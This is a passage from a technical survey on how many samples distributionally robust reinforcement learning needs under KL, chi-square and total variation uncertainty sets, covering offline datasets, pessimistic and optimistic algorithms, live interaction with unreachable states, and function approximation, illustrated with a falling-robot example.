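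Lu and colleagues published the most general guarantee in September 2026. It covers KL, chi-square, total variation and Wasserstein sets, with or without a budget shared across actions. For KL and chi-square sets, the nominal model only has to be weakly communicating, meaning that, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, any state can be reached from any other under some policy. The radius must also be small enough to keep every nominal transition possible. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius suffices. Learning a policy requires SAH_σ²/(p_min²ε²) samples. With a total variation radius of 0.1, H_σ = 10 and p_min = 0.001, this is about five million times the bound of Yang, Chen and Chi, which makes the stronger assumption of a single group of states.

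No matching lower bound seems to exist for KL or chi-square sets with average reward. For chi-square sets, though, the example of the fallen robot suggests that the number of samples must grow with the square of the span. Let every radius be 1, and suppose that in the simulator an upright robot falls with probability 0.0001, rolling works with probability 0.510 and pushing works with probability 0.505. In the worst case, the robot falls with probability 0.01, rolling works with probability of about 0.010 and pushing with probability of about 0.005. The robust average reward is then about 0.50 for rolling and 0.33 for pushing, and H_σ is about 50, while H₀ is 2. Each simulated attempt has a variance of 0.25, and the learner has to detect a difference of order ε/H_σ, which takes on the order of H_σ²/ε² draws. This sketch is original and covers only one decision. If it extends to many states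 and actions as the other constructions do, equal radii prevent the surcharge for total variation sets but not for chi-square sets.

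## Fixed datasets and live interaction

In every comparison so far, the learner could ask a simulator for a next state from any state and action. A hospital has only its past records, and a robot training on a real floor has to continue from wherever its last action took it. These limits affect ordinary learning too, so they don't automatically change how many samples robust learning needs relative to ordinary learning. That ratio stays the same if a dataset covers every state and action. It can rise if the dataset covers only the states and actions a good policy visits, and under total variation it can become infinite if the learner has to collect its own data.

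### Datasets that cover every state and action

Each row of a fixed dataset records a state, the action that someone took there and the next state. Shi and colleagues consider rows whose state–action pairs are independent draws from some fixed distribution, with next states from the nominal model. Let μ_min be the share of rows that belong to the rarest pair. For a total variation set, the number of rows needed is

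1 / (μ_min (1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²),

up to constants and logarithms. The upper and lower bounds match over the same ranges of ε as with a simulator.

This is the simulator's rate with 1/μ_min in place of SA. A dataset of n rows contains about nμ_min rows for the rarest pair. A learner can discard surplus rows until every pair has that many, which leaves the kind of table a simulator produces. If the dataset covers all pairs equally, μ_min is 1/(SA) and the two rates agree. If the rarest of 10,000 pairs appears in only one row in a million, then with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 the ordinary learner needs a trillion rows instead of ten billion, and the robust learner with σ = 0.1 needs a hundred billion instead of one billion. Both requirements rise by a factor of 100, so the robust learner still needs one tenth as many rows as the ordinary one.

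The discarding argument works for any shape of uncertainty set, so the simulator's upper bounds for chi-square and KL sets also carry over to fixed datasets. The lower bounds carry over if the two actions that are hard to tell apart are also the rarest in the dataset.

Real logs rarely cover every action. If a robot's operators never tried to get it up by pushing, μ_min is zero and the formula gives infinity. But the log may contain thousands of successful attempts at rolling, which could be enough to learn a good policy.

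### Datasets that cover a good policy

Concentrability measures how well a dataset covers the states and actions that a good policy visits. Let d(s,a) be the share of its time, discounted by γ per step, that the best policy spends on the pair (s,a), and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the dataset. Li and colleagues (2022) used the coefficient

C = max over (s,a) of min{d(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a).

Pairs that the best policy never visits drop out, however little data they have. The cap of 1/S limits the influence of pairs that it visits very often. For the ordinary problem, Li and colleagues obtained the rate

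SC / ((1−γ)³ε²).

A dataset that covers all state-action pairs equally has C of at most A, which matches the simulator benchmark. A dataset recorded while running the best policy has C of at most 1, so with 10 actions it can be a tenth of the size. But the guarantee then covers only the given starting states, because the dataset may contain nothing about the others.

A robust learner needs a dataset that covers more states, because its policy has to work under kernels that lead to different states. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) defines a robust coefficient C_rob. It has the same form as C, but d(s,a) refers to the best robust policy, and the maximum also runs over every kernel in the uncertainty set.

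As an original example, suppose that an upright robot falls with nominal probability 0.001 and a fallen one gets up with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a robot that starts upright spends about 0.2 per cent of its time on the floor. In a KL set of radius 0.1, the chance of falling can rise to 3.7 per cent and the chance of getting up can drop to 28 per cent, which can raise the time on the floor to 11 per cent. If the dataset consists of nominal runs of this same policy, C is 1 and C_rob is about 58. Robustness therefore raises the number of samples required by increasing the coefficient, in addition to any increase at a fixed coefficient.

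Total variation sets require still more of the dataset. Because the adversary can send the process to any state, the best robust policy visits every state under some kernel in the set. C_rob is then finite only if the dataset contains that policy's action in all S states, though it can omit the other actions. With 1,000 states and σ = 0.1, SC_rob is at least one divided by the smallest share that any of these S pairs has in the dataset. KL and chi-square sets, by contrast, only reweight transitions that the simulator already makes, so a log of nominal runs eventually contains every state that the worst case can reach.

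### Why a robust learner still needs pessimism

Robust value iteration assumes the worst case for the gap between the simulator and the world, but it does not protect the learner from having too little data. If the log contains two attempts at pushing, both successful, a learner with a KL set treats pushing as risk-free, although its true chance of success may be 0.1. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each state makes this error worse, because it favours actions whose few recorded outcomes were lucky.

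The remedy in ordinary offline learning is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from the value of each pair that the dataset covers poorly. Shi and Chi's algorithm, DRVI-LCB, adds this step to DRVI. (LCB stands for lower confidence bound.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, the penalty for a pair with N rows is

1 / (σ(1−γ) √(p̂N)),

where p̂ is the smallest non-zero frequency among the pair's observed next states. The penalty never exceeds about 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, and a pair without any rows receives this maximum. With γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and p̂ = 0.001, a pair with a thousand rows gets a penalty of 100 and so counts as nearly worthless. A million rows reduce the penalty to about 3. The factor √p̂ reflects the large errors that rare transitions cause in a KL worst case, and an ordinary penalty does not need it. Each round still shrinks the planning error by the factor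 γ.

Shi and Chi proved that DRVI-LCB succeeds with

SC_rob / (p_min (1−γ)⁴ σ² ε²)

rows, up to logarithms. Here p_min covers only the transitions that follow the best robust policy's actions. The dataset must also exceed a minimum size that does not depend on ε, one divided by the product of the rarest pair's share and the rarest transition probability in the dataset. If these are one in a million and one in a thousand, the minimum is a billion rows. It applies even when the rare pair is one that no good policy would use.

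In the earlier example, with p_min = 0.001 and σ = 1, this upper bound is 100,000 times the ordinary offline rate if their coefficients are equal. The ratio is the same with a simulator. Much of the excess must come from the proof, because the bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

The lower bounds cover two ranges of radii. For σ up to about 1−γ, no method can succeed with substantially fewer rows than SC_rob/((1−γ)³ε²), so the price is at least about 1 at equal coefficients. For radii somewhat below log(1/p_min), where KL sets begin to contain every possible transition with certainty, the lower bound is

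SC_rob / (p_min (1−γ)² σ² ε²).

The lower bound exceeds the ordinary rate only if p_min is below about (1−γ)/σ². For example, with γ = 0.9999, p_min = 10⁻⁷ and σ = 10.6, the lower bound is about 9 times the ordinary rate and the upper bound about 900 million times. The theorem also requires an effective horizon of at least 2e⁸, or about 6,000 steps, so it does not apply at γ = 0.99. The simulator bounds of 2026 are much tighter, but nobody seems to have extended them to partial coverage.

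### Two minima, one inside the other

Shi and Chi's penalty relies on counting rows for each pair and on the formula for KL sets. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a second minimum. They first construct a confidence region, which contains every nominal kernel that is reasonably consistent with the dataset. For each policy they then compute

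J(π) = min over kernels P in the region of [ min over kernels in the uncertainty set around P of the value of π ],

and they return the policy with the highest J. The inner minimum accounts for the difference between the simulator and the world, and the outer one for the shortage of data.

This construction also explains why the dataset has to cover only one policy. With high probability, the region contains the true nominal kernel, so J never exceeds a policy's true robust value. The returned policy's J is at least as high as the best robust policy's. Its true robust value is therefore at least the best policy's J, and its loss is at most the amount by which J underestimates the best policy's true robust value. Errors about other policies can only lower their J, which does not weaken this bound.

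For tasks of H steps with a separate kernel at each step, their total variation bound is

C′H⁴S²A / ε²

recorded runs. The coefficient C′ averages the squared ratio between the time that the best robust policy spends on a pair and the pair's share of the data, and takes the worst such average over all kernels in the set. The ordinary offline rate for these tasks is SCH³/ε² runs. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and equal coefficients, the robust bound is a million times higher. But the bound does not contain σ, so it gives the same figure at σ = 0, where there is no robustness to pay for. The excess arises because the confidence region has to limit the error in all S²A entries of each kernel, as the earliest simulator proofs did.

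For KL sets, Blanchet and colleagues' bound includes a factor that is exponential in H. They note that Shi and Chi's techniques would remove this factor when the number of states is finite, but the bound would again depend on p_min and the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. Neither paper gives a tight bound on how many samples are needed under partial coverage.

### A robot that never falls in training

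A learner that interacts with the nominal environment, unlike one with a fixed dataset, can decide what to try next. It runs episodes from the same starting state and can change its policy between them, but it cannot jump to a state of its choice. This limit matters little for an ordinary learner, because a state that no policy reaches has no effect on the value of any policy, but a robust policy under total variation may depend on such states.

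A hypothetical warehouse robot has three states: loading, carrying, and fallen. It alternates between loading and carrying, earns 1 per step in both, and never falls under the nominal model. When fallen, it earns nothing and can either roll or push. One of these actions always returns it to loading and the other always leaves it on the floor, but the learner does not know which is which. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the uncertainty set is a total variation set of radius 0.1.

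With a simulator, the problem is trivial. If each state has two actions, one draw from each of the six state–action pairs reproduces the kernel exactly, and DRVI then finds the best robust policy. In live interaction, every episode starts with loading and the robot never falls, so no number of episodes will include an attempt at getting up. But in the worst case the robot falls with probability 0.1 at each step, so its robust value depends heavily on what it does on the floor. The table gives the robust value from the loading state.

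| Policy on the floor | If rolling works | If pushing works |
|---|---|---|
| Always roll | 90.1 | 9.2 |
| Always push | 9.2 | 90.1 |
| Toss a fair coin at each attempt | 82.1 | 82.1 |

A wrong guess leads to a loss of about 81. Guessing by coin toss limits the loss to about 8, but more interaction cannot reduce it further. For any ε below 7.9, no finite number of samples is enough for the robust learner. An ordinary learner judged from the same starting state doesn't need to learn anything about the floor, so robustness requires infinitely many additional samples.

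Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, proved the general result with a similar pair of models. They measure a learner by its regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy it used. If a learner gradually finds the best policy, its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K. Both models have a good state and a bad state. Every episode starts in the good state, and under the nominal kernel the learner never leaves it. In the bad state, two actions return the learner to the good state with different probabilities. Every algorithm has expected regret of order σHK or more in at least one of the models, so its average regret per episode does not approach zero as K grows.

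The result covers policies that choose each action from only the current state and time step. In the warehouse example, a robot with memory could try rolling after its first real fall, switch to pushing if that failed, and remember which one worked, so it would lose very little. A designer could also start some training episodes with the robot already on the floor, which would give the learner part of the freedom that a simulator provides.

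### Falls that are possible but very rare

The difficulty remains even if every state is technically reachable. Lu and colleagues point out that the nominal robot could fall with probability 2^(−H). With H = 100, this is about one in 10³⁰, so the learner would almost certainly still never see a fall. Dong and colleagues (2022) assumed that the nominal kernel could reach every state and reported regret of order √K. Lu and colleagues reject this claim because, they say, the proof misapplies a lemma.

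An original calculation shows that the importance of such a rare fall depends on the uncertainty set. A total variation set of radius 0.1 raises its probability to 10 per cent, and a KL set of radius 1 raises it to about 1.6 per cent. With either set, the learner must be able to get up from a fall that it never observes. A chi-square set of radius 1 raises the probability to only about 10⁻¹⁵, so the learner can safely ignore the floor. A chi-square set of radius σ raises a small probability p to about √(σp). If a wrong action on the floor reduces the return by up to H, ignoring the floor reduces it by at most about H²√(σp) over an episode. A fall that matters at accuracy ε therefore has a probability of at least about ε²/(σH⁴), so the learner can observe it within a number of steps polynomial in H and 1/ε. KL sets have no such polynomial limit, because the worst-case probability shrinks only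 in proportion to 1/log(1/p).

### A worst state with value zero

Lu and colleagues recover a positive result for total variation by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. This holds, for example, if the process has a fail state, where it earns nothing and which it never leaves. It also holds without a fail state if a fallen robot's nominal probability of getting up is at most σ, because in the worst case the robot then stays on the floor.

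The assumption works because the adversary always moves probability to the worst state. If that state is worth zero, the moved probability contributes nothing to the average, and the learner needs no data to know this. The worst-case average becomes

(1−σ) × min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′),

where p ranges over the rows that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/(1−σ). None of these rows contains a transition that the nominal environment never makes, so interaction can provide all the relevant data.

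The warehouse problem satisfies the assumption if we add a fourth state, in which the robot is permanently wrecked. The adversary now wrecks the robot instead of knocking it over. The robot's robust value from the loading state is then 9.2 whatever it would do on the floor, down from a best of 90.1, so the learner no longer has to know how to get up. The problem has become learnable because the uncertainty set now includes damage that no policy can repair. Adding an unreachable fail state changes nothing in an ordinary problem, where σ is zero, so the assumption is a restriction only when σ is positive. In that case, a designer who adds a fail state just to satisfy the assumption may end up solving a different problem.

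Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm explores through optimism. It adds a bonus to the robust value of each state-action pair with little data, then follows the policy that looks best. If the pair turns out to be bad, the new data reduce its bonus. An offline learner cannot collect new data to correct itself, so it subtracts a penalty instead. Lu and colleagues' algorithm also keeps a lower estimate of each value, which helps set the bonus, and caps the upper estimate at min{H, 1/σ}, the largest possible span. At the end it returns one of the policies it has used, chosen at random.

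It finds an ε-optimal robust policy within

min{H, 1/σ} × H²SA / ε²

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. The ordinary online benchmark is H³SA/ε² episodes, so the price is at most 1/max{1, σH}, just as in the simulator theorem with H as the effective horizon. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the robust learner needs about a tenth as many episodes as the ordinary one. The guarantee applies only if ε is at most a constant times min{1, 1/(σH)}, or 0.1 in this example. Lu and colleagues give no lower bound for robust problems that satisfy the assumption, so the saving could be larger. They also compare their rate with the simulator rate of Shi and colleagues, but they count episodes, each with H transitions, whereas the simulator rate counts single draws.

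Stock control is a natural case for the assumption. Lu and colleagues study a shop that permanently enters an emergency state if its unfilled customer orders exceed a limit B. If the shop can store I items and order up to Q at a time, their bound has (B+I)Q in place of SA. The policy protects the shop against shifts in demand after training.

A designer can also avoid unreachable states by choosing a different uncertainty set. One option is the set of all kernels that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/(1−σ), without the additional loss of probability σ. Lu and colleagues show that their algorithm also learns this problem, but only if the discount factor is at most 1−σ. At σ = 0.1 this limits the effective horizon to 10 steps, so the result does not show how many samples robustness requires at long horizons.

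### When there are too many states to count

All these rates grow with the number of states, so a robot whose states include camera images would need far too many samples. Function approximation replaces the table of values or transition probabilities with a family of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, so that data from one state also contribute to the estimates for similar states.

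For fixed datasets, Blanchet and colleagues' double minimum requires only a way to construct a confidence region. They work out the details for two families with infinitely many states, one based on kernel methods and one on wide neural networks, and for processes whose state consists of parts that each depend on only a few others. In all cases the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded runs, if the data cover the best robust policy under every transition kernel in the uncertainty set. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) treats linear models with uncertainty sets defined by total variation distance. Its pessimistic algorithm improves on earlier bounds by a factor of at least about d, the number of features that describe a state and action, and estimating the variance carefully improves the bound further.

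*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) proves a bound for live interaction that contains neither S nor A. Its algorithm starts with a family of candidate value functions. After each episode, it keeps the candidates that nearly satisfy the robust Bellman equation on the data so far, then follows the one with the highest estimated value at the starting state. To find the worst case, it fits a second function that gives the dual variables for all states and actions, instead of searching for each variable separately.

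The number of episodes depends on what Ghosh and colleagues call the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D. This is roughly the length of the longest possible sequence of policies in which each policy can expose an error in some candidate that was almost undetectable in the data from the earlier policies. If D is small, new policies soon stop exposing such errors. D is of order SA for a full table and about the number of features for a linear model.

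Their bound for total variation sets is

H⁵ min{H, 1/σ}² D L / ε²

transitions, where L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions of both kinds. In a table, L is also of order SA. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, H = 100 and σ = 0.1, this is about a billion times Lu and colleagues' bound, once both count transitions. The new bound is useful where a table is impossible, but it does not measure the price of robustness. For chi-square sets, (1+√σ)² replaces min{H, 1/σ}², and for KL sets σ² does. At σ = 0 all three sets contain only the nominal model, yet the formulas give multiples of H⁷, H⁵ and zero. The KL formula cannot be correct there, since even the ordinary problem requires data. It also lacks p_min, which every polynomial KL bound needs, even with a simulator.

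Ghosh and colleagues also assume that applying the robust Bellman update to any candidate in the family produces another candidate in the family. This is a strong condition, because the worst-case update can turn a simple function into a complicated one. And they require every kernel in the uncertainty set to use only transitions that are possible in the nominal environment. KL and chi-square sets satisfy this automatically, but total variation sets need a further assumption. A neural network cannot replace that assumption in the warehouse example, where the two models produce identical data and differ only in how the robot gets up after a fall, because the robot never falls in the data.
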